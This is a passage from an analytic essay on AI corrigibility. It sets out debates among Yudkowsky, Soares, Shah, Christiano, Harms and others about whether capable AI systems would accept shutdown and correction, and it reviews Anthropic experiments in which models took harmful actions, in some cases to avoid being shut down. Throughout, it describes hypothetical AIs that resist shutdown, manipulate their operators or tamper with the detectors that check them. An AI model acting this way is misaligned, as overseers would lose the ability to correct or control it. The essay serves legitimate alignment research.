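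### How much a failed search proves

In November 2021 Yudkowsky replied to people who claimed to have solved the problem. He said that MIRI had already considered the solutions published elsewhere, and that they fail to scale to powerful agents. His example, a system whose training leaves out shutdowns, resembles a 2016 proposal by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, which relies on learning algorithms such as Q-learning. His objection is fair, since a powerful agent could work out what a shutdown is without having experienced one.

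The objection fits the later proposals less well. Thornley's, Hudson's and Nayebi's all came after 2021, and Thornley explicitly assumes an agent that knows people might shut it down and could stop them, so its acceptance doesn't depend on ignorance. Yudkowsky could still argue that POST fails to scale in another way. The proof only covers cases where the agent has to give something up to resist. Suppose a powerful agent finds that it can make more paperclips by taking over the building where its operators work, however long it has left. It will take over the building to do so, and the operators will lose their access to the button as a side effect. Neutrality doesn't prevent this, because the agent isn't giving anything up to live longer.

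MIRI may well have considered incomplete preferences too. Soares had an argument that agents would tend to complete them, and Wentworth and Lorell published it in 2023. But Petersen has since given good reasons to doubt that argument for single agents. If MIRI did reject the idea, that is evidence against it only to the extent that MIRI's reasons were good, and people outside MIRI can assess those reasons only if somebody writes them down.

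The workshop's failure to find a corrigible design is mainly evidence that the problem isn't easy. Suppose someone starts out equally confident that such a design is easy to find, that it is hard to find, and that none exists. Suppose they also expect a good group to find an easy design 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. After the group fails, their confidence should be 5% that the problem is easy, 45% that it is hard, and 50% that it has no solution. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why it would take many more such failures to distinguish a hard problem from an impossible one. Yudkowsky mostly claimed that the problem is hard, so the workshop supports him to that extent.

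More failed designs from the same group of researchers would be weaker evidence that corrigibility is anti-natural than their number suggests, because the researchers shared assumptions. If they were all looking for a utility function that makes an expected utility maximizer accept shutdown, their attempts would all fail for the same reason, and later failures would reveal little new.

Yudkowsky probably learned more from how the designs failed than from how many failed. In the 2015 paper, each repair creates a new fault. Raising the value of shutdown makes the agent seek it, and balancing that value against the value of continuing to operate gives the agent no reason to keep its button working. We would expect this if corrigibility conflicts with something basic in these agents. The later work partly continues the pattern, since every design that avoids resistance gives up complete preferences,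 an accurate planning model or a single scale of value. But none of these is obviously a capability. An excellent engineer may have no preference between two careers and may refuse to sell her children at any price. To show that corrigibility is anti-natural in Yudkowsky's sense, someone would have to show that giving up one of these things makes an agent worse at hard tasks. The only loss measured so far is a few coins in a gridworld.

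## Whether accepting correction could itself be the goal

Soares and his 2015 co-authors started with an agent that had some other goal and tried to make it tolerate a shutdown button. Ngo raised a different idea near the end of the 5 September 2021 session. He thought a mind could have something like obedience as its rough goal just as plausibly as making paperclips. Planning in such a mind would serve obedience, so better planning need not make it less obedient.

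### Obedience and paperclips

Ngo first claimed that something like deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties instead of results, is a fairly natural way for minds to operate. Yudkowsky answered that if this were true, bureaucracies and books of regulations would be a lot more efficient than they are. Ngo then narrowed the claim to obedience. He imagined training an agent on a large amount of data that roughly rewards obedience, and expected this to produce a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. He admitted that people do plenty of things that go against that instinct, but he considered it a pretty good starting point.

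Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant an instinct as strong as the human instinct to maximize genetic fitness. Humans have no such instinct, even though evolution selected their ancestors for genetic fitness. He argued that optimizing hard for one thing produces a desire for other things that happened to go along with it. Ngo replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them aim for it. An AI trained on human text differs in this respect, because it would have the concept of obedience before anyone rewarded it for obeying.

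But Yudkowsky also thought paperclips would be easier to train than obedience even if training could instil exactly the desire its designers had in mind. In his logged discussion with Ngo, he explained this with the book of regulations. Reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. Suppose you ask a courier to get a parcel to Leeds by noon. She can work out what to do about a flat tyre or a closed bridge. If you give her rules instead of trusting her judgment, you need one for the tyre, one for the bridge, and more for everything else that might happen. Yudkowsky said an effective rulebook for the real world would be unmanageably long.

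This is a good argument against replacing a planner with a list of rules, and Ngo accepted it. But it doesn't explain why high-level goals about results should be more natural than high-level goals about duties, which was his narrower question. "Do what your operators ask" is as short as "make paperclips", and an AI could use everything it knows about tyres and bridges to carry it out. Yudkowsky suggested returning to why obedience is unnatural compared with paperclips, but on 8 September Ngo proposed starting somewhere else.

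Obedience has a problem that the rulebook doesn't show. Suppose an AI tries to maximize the number of orders it obeys. If its operator gives three orders a day, it can score only 3, but it could score 1,000 by getting her to give a thousand trivial orders, so it has a reason to manipulate her. It also has a reason to keep her from ordering a shutdown, because that would be the last order it ever obeyed. An AI that treats obedience as a quantity to produce is therefore no more corrigible than one that makes paperclips. To be corrigible, it would have to follow each order as it comes, without trying to influence which orders it gets.

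Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was following the discussion, suggested why people might want such an AI even if it were less effective. He thought that deontology is more about coordination than optimization. Rule-followers are easier to predict, so people prefer to deal with them and accept some loss of competence. Ngo agreed.

### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Shah made a more general objection in November 2021, in a conversation that MIRI later published. He thought that Yudkowsky and Soares, like the 2015 paper, assumed that someone imposes corrigibility "from the outside" on a system that already has a goal. He asked why the goal couldn't be a corrigible one. His example was CIRL, which Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley had developed. In CIRL the AI's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it isn't sure what they are. It starts with a probability for each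 possible set of preferences and a model of how someone with those preferences would behave. It updates the probabilities as it watches the human.

Suppose a robot clearing a desk finds a pile of papers. It estimates a 0.9 probability that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to the owner, and a 0.1 probability that they are her tax papers, in which case throwing them out is worth −40. If the robot throws them out immediately, the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If it interrupts her to ask, it loses 1 but can leave the papers alone when she wants them, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Asking has the higher expected utility, so the robot asks even without a rule telling it to.

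Now suppose she is too far away to ask, so the robot picks up the papers, and she shouts at it to stop. According to its model, there is a 95% chance that she would shout if they were tax papers, and a 5% chance that she would shout by mistake if they were rubbish. The probability that they are rubbish falls to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

Throwing them out is now worth about 0.32 × 10 − 0.68 × 40 = −24, so the robot stops.

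A year later, the robot has watched her sort so many papers that it starts with a probability of 0.999 that a similar pile is rubbish. Throwing it out is worth 9.95 and asking is worth 8.99, so the robot no longer asks. If she shouts, the probability falls only to about 0.98, and throwing the papers out is still worth about 9. The robot decides she has made a mistake and carries on. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. The robot obeyed her because her shout was evidence of what she wanted, and once it thinks it already knows what she wants, it has no reason to obey.

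Shah accepted this and agreed that a CIRL agent would not let people shut it down. But he didn't see why it wouldn't have learned to do what humans want by that point. If the robot's 0.999 is accurate, its owner has little reason to object.

Yudkowsky replied that the whole difficulty is making the robot's beliefs accurate. He said nobody knows a starting set of probabilities, or a model linking human behaviour to human preferences, that would lead an AI to what people really want after enough observation, and he didn't expect anyone to find one. If somebody did, the AI wouldn't need to be corrigible. It would refuse to let people switch it off, which would be fine because by assumption it would have the right goal. So he didn't count CIRL as an example of a corrigible agent.

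In the example, suppose that the robot has always seen its owner throw away papers with coffee stains, and her tax papers have coffee stains. It is then 99.9% sure that she wants them thrown away, which is false, and her shout can't change its mind. CIRL works well when the robot is uncertain about what its owner wants, but fails when a wrong model makes it confident. Christiano had made the same criticism in *Corrigibility* (2017). He wrote that if an agent infers somebody's values slightly differently from how she would on reflection, they become adversaries. He considered this quite likely, because the agent's model will inevitably be wrong somewhere.

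### What the uncertain agent wants

Shah said that a CIRL agent would still spend a long time asking what people want and would be very careful about anything irreversible. Yudkowsky added that it would also be "making itself smarter as fast as possible". He said that he too would ask a lot of questions if he woke up in an alien world, and that he isn't corrigible. Shah thought the motives were different, because Yudkowsky would be trying not to get killed, whereas the CIRL agent wants to help. Yudkowsky answered that the agent wants to fulfil what it takes to be the true utility function, and that early on it may suspect this consists of helping humans. Shah agreed that this was more accurate.

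Yudkowsky gave the example of a weak agent that can either grab or not grab the hand of a person about to fall off a cliff. Almost any preferences it might have learned from people will favour the rescue. He compared this to humans eating healthily in an environment without ice cream. With more options, the agent might find something it prefers to anything humans want. He added that an agent that reflects on itself might notice early that its interests agree with those of humans in the short term but not in the long term.

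On 7 November, Ngo made an objection that Yudkowsky endorsed. He applied Shah's description to AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft, replacing "goodness" with "winningness". AlphaStar sends out scouts to learn more about how to win, and while it is unsure, it acts conservatively and does things that are known to help, but nobody would call this deference to the opponent. Ngo argued that describing a CIRL agent as unsure of its goal is equivalent to describing it as having a fixed goal and being unsure of some fact about humans. Shah agreed and said he had proved this equivalence.

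If asking questions is only a kind of scouting, CIRL can't show that a coherent agent would accept a correction it believed to be mistaken. It does show that a coherent agent can ask questions and avoid irreversible steps while it still has something to learn, which Shah said was all he had meant to claim. Yudkowsky agreed that expected utility maximization doesn't rule out learning what to value, and said he had written down the same idea in 2001 under the name "external reference semantics".

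At one point in this exchange, Yudkowsky assumed what he was trying to prove. He observed that an agent with an uncertain utility function is coherent, with no circular preferences or incoherent bets, and continued, "so, of course, it is antithetical in its intrinsic nature to corrigibility". This follows only if coherence and corrigibility conflict, which Shah was disputing. The problem of fully updated deference is a better argument that CIRL isn't corrigible, because anyone can work through it without already accepting the conclusion.

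Shah later compared an AI that accepts correction to a parent who is accidentally hurting a child and stops when the child cries. The parent is far more capable, but the child knows where it hurts. This is a fair point about how long deference might last, since people could still know things about their own wishes that even a very intelligent AI does not. But parents also overrule a crying child when they think it is for the child's good, as when they take the child to the dentist.

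### Surviving a mistake

Soares tried to rephrase what he thought Yudkowsky was saying. Corrigibility, he wrote, is meant for surviving our inability to get the design right on the first try, not for a CIRL agent without bugs, which people could just run. In his view, CIRL doesn't have this property and is somewhat tangential to it.

An AI company might therefore see a young, weak AI accept every correction and still not know whether it is corrigible. Soares listed three possible explanations. The AI might be corrigible. It might instead be pursuing what is good and accept the correction because it agrees with it. Or it might be pursuing something else and have calculated that accepting the correction serves its goals better than risking a shutdown. Shah added that a young AI might also accept corrections out of unthinking routine. According to Soares, you can tell that a CIRL agent isn't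 corrigible because it stops accepting corrections when it is "old and strong".

He also said he wanted the AI to understand that its makers are trying to build something they can't yet define, and that its picture of their wishes might be flawed. It would therefore accept brain surgery even when its best model predicted that they were about to make a big mistake by their own standards. The robot with the coffee-stained papers would stop when its owner shouted, even though it was still 98% sure she was wrong.

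This requirement is stricter than Shah's and harder to meet with ordinary uncertainty. The robot can assign a probability to its model being broken, but its resulting estimate then already accounts for that possibility, and once it is confident enough, it will override her again. If it underestimates how often its model is broken, more evidence may not help. The robot has to give her order some weight beyond its value as evidence of her preferences.

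### Two meanings of the word

Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "corrigibility". Shah said that people at CHAI, Russell's research centre in Berkeley, distinguished between "corrigibility_MIRI" and "corrigibility_Paul", after Paul Christiano, and that he had fallen out of the habit. He had been using the word for AIs whose makers specify how the AI should find out what to do, rather than what results it should produce.

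Yudkowsky replied that this was absolutely not what he had meant by "corrigibility", a name he had picked from suggestions after inventing the concept. He meant the properties of an AI's motivation that keep it from wanting to kill you when you haven't built it exactly right. His examples included having a low impact on the world, not optimizing too hard, and making plans that people can abort. He noted that some of these may be less anti-natural than others.

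Christiano was thinking of an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preferences about how it behaves towards her. It switches off when she presses the button because she wants it to at that moment. It doesn't need carefully balanced incentives or new evidence about her deeper values. Christiano thought the agent wouldn't need a very accurate model of people either, since it isn't hard to predict that somebody wants her robot to switch off when she presses "off" and doesn't want it to lie to her.

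Christiano expected this kind of corrigibility to correct itself. An agent that only roughly understands its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer wants it to understand them better, so it will help her improve it. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does no harm, rather than on a balance beam. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he wanted a design that could withstand its makers' mistakes. When Yudkowsky looked at Christiano's essay during the conversation with Shah, he thought Christiano used "corrigibility" in about the same way he did, though he allowed that he might be reading his own views into it.

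Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how an AI could become corrigible. Yudkowsky wanted a principle simple enough for people to formalize and check, because an AI might reconsider an apparently simple rule as it became more intelligent and arrive at extreme behaviour. Christiano hoped the AI would pick up corrigible ways of reasoning while people supervised its reasoning step by step. He didn't expect it to consult a principle explicitly. He conceded that corrigibility learned this way can't protect against failures of the learning itself.

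Soares mentioned a similar idea, in which a "fractally corrigible" AI would, at every step, do what it predicts a human would want, in a corrigible way, instead of organizing its thinking around a goal. This was the closest anyone in the conversation came to taking up the strongest form of Shah's suggestion. Soares had little hope for it, though he doubted that he could state its supporters' case to their satisfaction. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say that such a mind is possible, but that ordinary training on many kinds of task would favour thinking organized around a goal. Soares also denied that anyone at MIRI had wanted corrigibility to fail. He wrote that the 2015 paper was an attempt to show that corrigibility's conflict with optimization was only superficial, and that "we failed".

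### A plan for aliens

Shah then posed a better test of the argument than CIRL. He recalled Yudkowsky's view that a plan is dangerous even if the AI that made it doesn't carry it out, and that corrigibility is contrary to what makes plans work. He asked whether this meant that he or Yudkowsky, with enhanced intelligence, could not write a plan to help an alien civilization improve its world while keeping the plan corrigible to the aliens. Shah found this hard to believe, but didn't see how Yudkowsky could avoid predicting it.

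Soares replied, "I'd be capable of helping aliens optimize their world, sure", but said he wouldn't be motivated to. Yudkowsky again used baby-eating aliens as his example, this time the Babyeaters from one of his stories. He said he knew what it would mean to help them corrigibly and could do it if some outside power offered him a large enough reward, but otherwise he wouldn't want to, because he would rather they didn't eat babies. He said this wasn't a personal defect, and that any mind that didn't want exactly what the Babyeaters want would be in the same position.

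Shah concluded that the danger requires a badly motivated planner, and asked why it should be so hard to build one with better motives. Soares replied that aiming a powerful optimizer is the hard part. He said that the problem would be mostly solved if he were granted a powerful optimizer that only produces plans for corrigibly achieving a given goal.

These answers concede more than Soares and Yudkowsky seem to have noticed. If an intelligent human could write an effective plan that stays corrigible, such plans exist and a capable mind can find them. Yudkowsky had called corrigibility "anticoherent", but his example is a coherent agent who behaves corrigibly because somebody pays him to. The obstacle he describes is that the agent has other goals. Those goals could very often conflict with accepting correction, even if accepting correction is compatible with planning well.

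Yudkowsky could answer that the reward proves his point. Someone who defers to the Babyeaters for a reward will stop as soon as he can get it some other way, and a sufficiently capable agent will look for another way. This is true of someone who wants the reward, but it doesn't apply to a mind that wants to defer in the first place. We can learn no more about such a mind from the Babyeaters than from Yudkowsky's earlier alien.

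Shah later said he had misunderstood the remark about dangerous plans. He had thought it meant that any plan for building nanosystems is dangerous, whoever writes it. He now took it to mean that reading a superintelligence's plan doesn't make you any safer, because the superintelligence would have chosen a plan that convinces you. He also concluded that Yudkowsky objected to AIs that learn their goals for the same reason he objected to most other proposals, which is that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right target. That makes the question largely about training, where evidence from real systems can help.

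### Caring about what happens along the way

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky and Soares had left out a kind of motivation. His *Consequentialism and corrigibility* (2021) distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over from all other preferences. "Humans will eventually wind up in control" is about the final state, so an AI with this preference could take power from everybody and give it back later. That plan would violate the preference "Humans will remain in control", which also covers what happens in the meantime.

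Byrnes proposed an AI that wants, for example, both a lot of paperclips and for humans to remain in control. It would judge each possible plan by how well the plan fits both ideas. He thought a useful AI has to reason from ends to means and come up with new subgoals, since it must be able to invent powerful technologies or do original alignment research. But he suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares pictured only AIs that care about nothing except the distant future, and had overlooked partly consequentialist AIs that would be only modestly less powerful.

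A reader pointed out that the utility functions in the 2015 paper already cover the whole course of events, and Yudkowsky had told Ngo much the same about utility in general. So preferences about the path, which Byrnes suggested, were already possible in MIRI's mathematics, and allowing them isn't enough to solve the shutdown problem. His suggestion is more useful as a proposal about what to put into the utility function.

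Another reader imagined a logbook that records every event. An AI could then care about the path by caring only about the logbook's final contents. Byrnes replied that the AI will tamper with the logbook if it can, and will then look like any other goal-seeking agent. If it can't, the logbook is just a way of making it care about the path. A corrigible AI therefore mustn't be able to satisfy its preference by falsifying the record of whether people stayed in control.

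The same reader raised a harder problem. If designers build a detector for corrigible behaviour and reward the AI for satisfying it, the part of the AI that makes effective plans will treat fooling the detector as one more requirement. Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She judges her plans by her own idea of saving the rainforest, so she would refuse a machine that would merely make her believe she had saved it. But if you asked Sally and her colleague Ahmed, who also wants to save the rainforest, about twenty strange hypothetical cases, they would disagree about some. Byrnes acknowledged that an AI's idea of human control might differ from ours in the same way, and that the AI would need some way to notice when it was in an unfamiliar situation.

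A preference for human control could also be too strong. If the AI plans for humans to remain in control for the next century, it might overrule them when they decide, after careful thought, to hand some decision over to a machine. As with obedience, it matters whether the AI tries to maximize human control or simply doesn't interfere with it.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, has defended the more general view that an AI's motivations can be safe without being long-term consequentialist. An honest person, for example, usually won't tell one lie to prevent three other people from lying, because she cares about not lying herself and isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world. An AI might similarly refuse to resist shutdown, and wouldn't disable its shutdown button today to accept three shutdowns next week. Such an AI could still plan an entire research project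 while excluding every plan that involves resisting its operators.

The 2015 paper's objection to penalties applies here too, since a capable planner may look for loopholes in the restriction. It might never touch the button but choose a research schedule that keeps everyone too busy to press it. Someone who never lies can still mislead people with true statements, but a person who cares about honesty won't look for ways to do so. Whether an AI would treat its restriction as that person treats honesty, or as a legal technicality, depends on how well the restriction fits with its other motives. Yudkowsky expects the AI to treat it as a technicality, but neither his rulebook nor the problem of fully updated deference gives a reason to expect that.

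### Corrigibility as the only goal

Byrnes's AI has to weigh human control against paperclips, and it may give up human control if it can make enough paperclips. Max Harms, who works at MIRI but did this research independently, proposed in *0. CAST* (2024) to make corrigibility the AI's only goal. CAST stands for "Corrigibility As Singular Target". The AI would make paperclips only because the people in charge of it asked for them.

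For most of his career, Harms thought of corrigibility as a grab-bag of properties that might be incompatible with agency. He came to see it as a single, fairly simple idea that gives rise to obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be shut down or modified. He argued that corrigibility is almost unique among useful goals because an agent with this goal doesn't protect the goal from change. An AI that wants paperclips will resist becoming an AI that wants staples, but an almost corrigible AI should let its makers fix its flaws, and might even help them. This resembles Christiano's ravine, but Harms denied that corrigibility would emerge automatically from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences, and thought developers have to aim for it directly.

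This is the most direct answer to Shah's question. It also removes the conflict in Yudkowsky's Babyeater example, since the AI has no views of its own about babies, but this means it has no objection to eating them either. Harms warned that a corrigible AI is extremely vulnerable to misuse, so he wanted only wise representatives to control one. He also conceded that Yudkowsky might be right that almost-corrigible AIs would become less corrigible over time because corrigibility is anti-natural. He didn't know whether this tendency or the self-correcting one would prove stronger.

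Harms also tried to define corrigibility mathematically, and later added a note to his overview that the attempt had "failed catastrophically". He had wanted the AI to maximize its principal's power, meaning the ability of the person in charge to get what she values through her actions. In a simplified version where her actions completely reveal what she appears to want, the AI chooses a policy *f* to maximize

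E[*v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*′))]

Here *v* and *v*′ are two sets of values drawn independently at random. In each *f*, the first entry is what the person really values and the second is what her actions suggest she values. The formula uses *v* to score both results. Harms expected the AI to do best by following her actions, because it gets credit when acting on *v* scores higher than acting on *v*′.

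Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An obedient AI serves whatever the person orders. If *v* and *v*′ are the same, the two terms cancel and the AI scores 0. If they differ, it scores 1 − 0 = 1. They differ half the time, so its average score is 0.5.

Another AI serves poison, worth −100 to everybody, whenever the order matches what the person really wants, and otherwise serves what was ordered. If *v* and *v*′ are the same, both terms are −100 and the score is still 0. If they differ, the first term is 1, because the order doesn't match, and the second is −100, because it does. The score is then 1 − (−100) = 101, and the average is 50.5. This AI scores a hundred times better than the obedient one, but in practice it would poison nearly everyone, because people nearly always order the drink they want.

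Harms found the error in his formula while working on a toy problem, more than a year after publishing it. No reader seems to have noticed it before then. He still considers corrigibility a promising target, but even if the idea is as simple as he believes, it has so far been hard to write down correctly. He has suggested that training on examples might be safer than relying on such a formula, though the AI might then learn something other than what the examples were meant to teach.

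Harms also became less confident that an AI could reach full corrigibility through small improvements. Two AIs might behave almost equally well even though they are built so differently that no series of small adjustments would turn one into the other. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), Jeremy Gillen, another researcher, doubted that aiming for CAST would make a superintelligence behave better on a sufficiently early try. Conversations with Gillen had already persuaded Harms that developers would run out of visible faults to fix long before the AI was fully corrigible. He compared them to a mechanic who tinkers with a rattling engine until the noise stops. The mechanic can test the repair by driving the car, but testing a superintelligence by using it could cause a catastrophe.

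## Whether trained corrigibility carries over to more capable systems

Yudkowsky expected that an AI could pass every test its makers could safely run and still fail once it became powerful. On 6 November 2021 he told Shah, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". By optimization he meant the ability to find actions that lead to a chosen result. Something generalizes if it keeps working in situations unlike those in training. The fourth step of his argument is therefore a prediction that an AI will learn both optimization and corrigibility, but only the optimization will keep working on harder tasks.

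### From emails to nanomachines

Shah asked why people couldn't train an AI on a wide range of situations to do what a human would call the right thing. When Yudkowsky asked for an example, Shah described a hypothetical AI that replies to emails or tweets a user might have received, with the user rating whether each reply is good. They assumed for the moment that this AI is too weak to manipulate its raters. Yudkowsky called such training situations "weak-safe" because the AI can't do damage in them and people can judge its work fairly well.

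A pivotal act is nothing like answering emails, and Yudkowsky didn't think trainers could solve this problem by adding pivotal acts to the training. Suppose they ask a superintelligence for a billion nanomachine designs and plan to mark as bad every design that would wipe out humanity. He thought the first design would kill everyone, leaving nobody to mark the rest. Even if the trainers survived, they might find no good designs to reward, or be unable to tell good designs from bad ones. They would therefore have to teach corrigibility on tasks like answering emails and hope that it carries over to designing nanomachines.

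The AI's own thinking would also have changed by then. The part of the network that learned to keep the AI corrigible did so when the AI's thoughts were fairly simple, and that part would now have to steer kinds of thoughts that never came up in training.

Yudkowsky granted that none of this proves anything alone, since humans evolved on the savannah and can still work in the vacuum of space. He needed a reason why corrigibility would carry over less well than ability. Shah agreed that nobody had a good reason to call such an AI safe, but he saw no strong reason to call it unsafe either. He wouldn't have been hugely shocked if an AI learned what people want from the weak-safe examples alone. He also used the example of the red and blue cars against Yudkowsky, arguing that Yudkowsky would never accept that training a robot only on blue cars makes it bad at driving red ones.

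Shah guessed that Yudkowsky thought almost nothing generalizes, and that optimization is an exception because it is so useful. Yudkowsky said no, and referred him to the earlier arguments that corrigibility is anti-natural, including the one about the laser. The fourth step therefore depends heavily on the third. If the patterns that help a plan get around a power cut also help it get around an operator, better planning will weaken corrigibility. But if a coherent planner can be corrigible, this argument no longer applies, and the remaining worry is that training might fail to teach the right thing.

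The next day Soares gave a reason that doesn't depend on the laser. He wrote that useful patterns of thought are latent in the problems an AI faces. Good reasoning helps with chess, chemistry and programming, so training constantly reinforces it. He argued that the values people want an AI to have are not latent in those problems and have no simple boundary. Shah replied that a lot of human values are latent in the text of the internet, and that training on human ratings isn't far removed from values.

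Shah's reply has held up well. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks that models trained on human text now understand human values "fairly innately". But a model that predicts novels has to predict treacherous servants as well as loyal ones. Training on text gives it the concept of deference, which a system trained only on chess would lack, but later training still has to make the model disposed to defer.

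Shah most wanted a concrete case showing what the AI would do in the new situation and how that follows almost necessarily from its training. Earlier that day, Yudkowsky had told him a story about a system like MuZero that learns to play all the video games, predict text and images, solve puzzles and control robots. It learns to plan from the games, and it learns about people from the text they wrote. Eventually it notices that some of its problems depend on people, and it plans around them as it once planned around Goombas, the enemies in Super Mario Bros. Shah thought this would probably happen at some point.

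The story is a good illustration of how ability might carry over. But nobody in it trains the system to be corrigible, so it can't show why such training would fail. When Shah said on 7 November that he wished the claim that "optimization generalizes but corrigibility doesn't" were more concrete, Soares answered "+1".

### The sharp left turn

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) describes a fictional team called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs learn to pursue goals that the team describes in English and to answer moral questions correctly. They also learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The team decides that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes able to master subjects far from its training, such as bioengineering and psychology. It still applies what it learned about avoiding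 wishful thinking, but no longer what it learned about accepting shutdown.

Soares called this moment the "sharp left turn". It doesn't require an AI to redesign itself, since humans outdid the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

Soares compared capability to a well that systems slide into. He argued that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies everything people find out by counting apples. But that structure doesn't determine what a system aims for, and Soares thought there was no equally strong pull towards the aims its makers intended. He also thought that becoming more capable actively undermines corrigibility, because a system that reasons well will notice that it can't reach its aims after a shutdown, and this works against a trained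 habit of accepting one. He again wrote that this happens "by default", in the absence of technical solutions.

The lack of a pull would affect any trait that people try to train, while the damage falls particularly on corrigibility. *Sharp Left Turn*, a review of the idea, complains that many readers remember only that capabilities generalize further than alignment, and miss the specific dynamics that are supposed to break alignment. A model that stops being polite in an unfamiliar setting fits the general observation but is little evidence about those dynamics.

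Soares's evidence was human evolution, which Yudkowsky had also cited to Ngo. Natural selection gave apes hunger and sexual desire, which led them to leave many descendants. Those descendants became intelligent enough to understand genetic fitness, but they invented condoms. Their abilities also far surpassed those of other animals, for example in flying faster and higher.

The main criticism of this analogy is Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, which argues that evolution's sharp left turn happened for reasons specific to evolution, including the genetic bottleneck that Ngo had raised. Once culture let people pass on what they knew, human abilities could grow much faster than human genes changed. In Pope's view, AI training has no similar bottleneck whose removal would allow such a jump. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For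 the Sharp Left Turn* quotes his conclusion that alignment techniques will mostly keep working when capabilities jump, and that people can study the risks by experimenting on current systems.

Pope's criticism weakens the claim that the turn would be sudden more than the claim that it would lead away from the trained goal. Humans would have failed to pursue genetic fitness even if they had become intelligent more slowly. But evolution never gave them a desire for genetic fitness. It gave them hunger, which has survived agriculture, cities and spaceflight. Soares himself pointed out that intelligent people aren't tempted to rewire their brains to stop enjoying good meals. By the same analogy, an AI that actually liked accepting correction might go on liking it as it became more intelligent.

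Soares could answer that hunger rarely gets in the way of anything else people want, whereas accepting a shutdown gets in the way of nearly every goal an AI could have. People do override their hunger when they diet. So the analogy depends on whether training can make corrigibility something an AI wants, or only a reflex it follows until it has a reason not to. Steven Byrnes describes the disagreement in similar terms in *Sharp left turn discourse: an opinionated review* (2025). The optimist says that an AI with a robust motivation to be obedient will follow it in many different situations, while the pessimist asks whether the AI has that motivation.

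A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that even if scientific reasoning and the coherent pursuit of goals share a structure, an AI might become superhuman at science long before it starts to avoid shutdown. It could then do a great deal of useful science before any conflict with corrigibility appeared. The commenter compared this to matter and energy, which are the same thing at a deep level. Someone who knew this before the industrial revolution might have predicted that people with plenty of energy would soon make matter in bulk. They don't, because making even a small object takes an enormous amount of energy.

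### Training on conduct and training on reasons

Experiments on trained models can partly test this, but a failure to generalize may not be the failure Yudkowsky predicted. Suppose a company teaches a model to use metric units and to accept corrections, then trains it heavily on long, difficult tasks. If both habits weaken equally, the original training was shallow. If the model still uses metric units but stops accepting corrections, the failure is specific to corrigibility, as "anti-natural" implies.

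In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from many companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, in some cases to avoid being shut down. The frequency of these actions should be interpreted cautiously, because a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said the point of the exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison 2026).

The scenarios have been more useful for studying which training works. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of additional training and measured how often it took the harmful action, averaged over three scenarios. Most of the training used dilemmas much like the test scenarios, but one set had conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice.

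| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation as the test had surprisingly little effect. Training on the advice worked much better, although the model was only talking to somebody in those examples and the test required it to act by itself with tools. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the full method, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should think and behave. Without this step, the model took the harmful action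 19% of the time.

Training on the similar dilemmas also didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, whereas training on the advice did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such dilemmas, behaved almost perfectly in the test scenario but misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

These are ordinary training failures and successes. The advice result is evidence that safety training can generalize beyond its own examples, which supports Shah's refusal to assume the worst. But the training carried over to a new kind of situation in a model of the same capability, while Yudkowsky's prediction is about what happens when the model becomes far more capable. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale, although Anthropic has used them on every production model since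 Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements.

It is also unclear how much of this was corrigibility. Kutasov and colleagues give a sample of reasoning in which the model, after the advice training, decides to comply with its own decommissioning. It writes that a trustworthy AI accepts legitimate oversight even when the decision conflicts with its preferences, which is close to what Soares wanted. But it first concludes that senior management approved the decision and that the process was proper. A model that concluded otherwise might not comply. Soares had warned that an AI may accept a correction because it agrees with it, and a model's good ethical reasoning doesn't rule that out.

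The researchers also explain the original misbehaviour quite differently from Yudkowsky. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all safety training consisted of conversations without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model relied on what it had learned from text, treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story, and behaved as AIs in such stories do. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced one kind of misbehaviour from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about such dilemmas.

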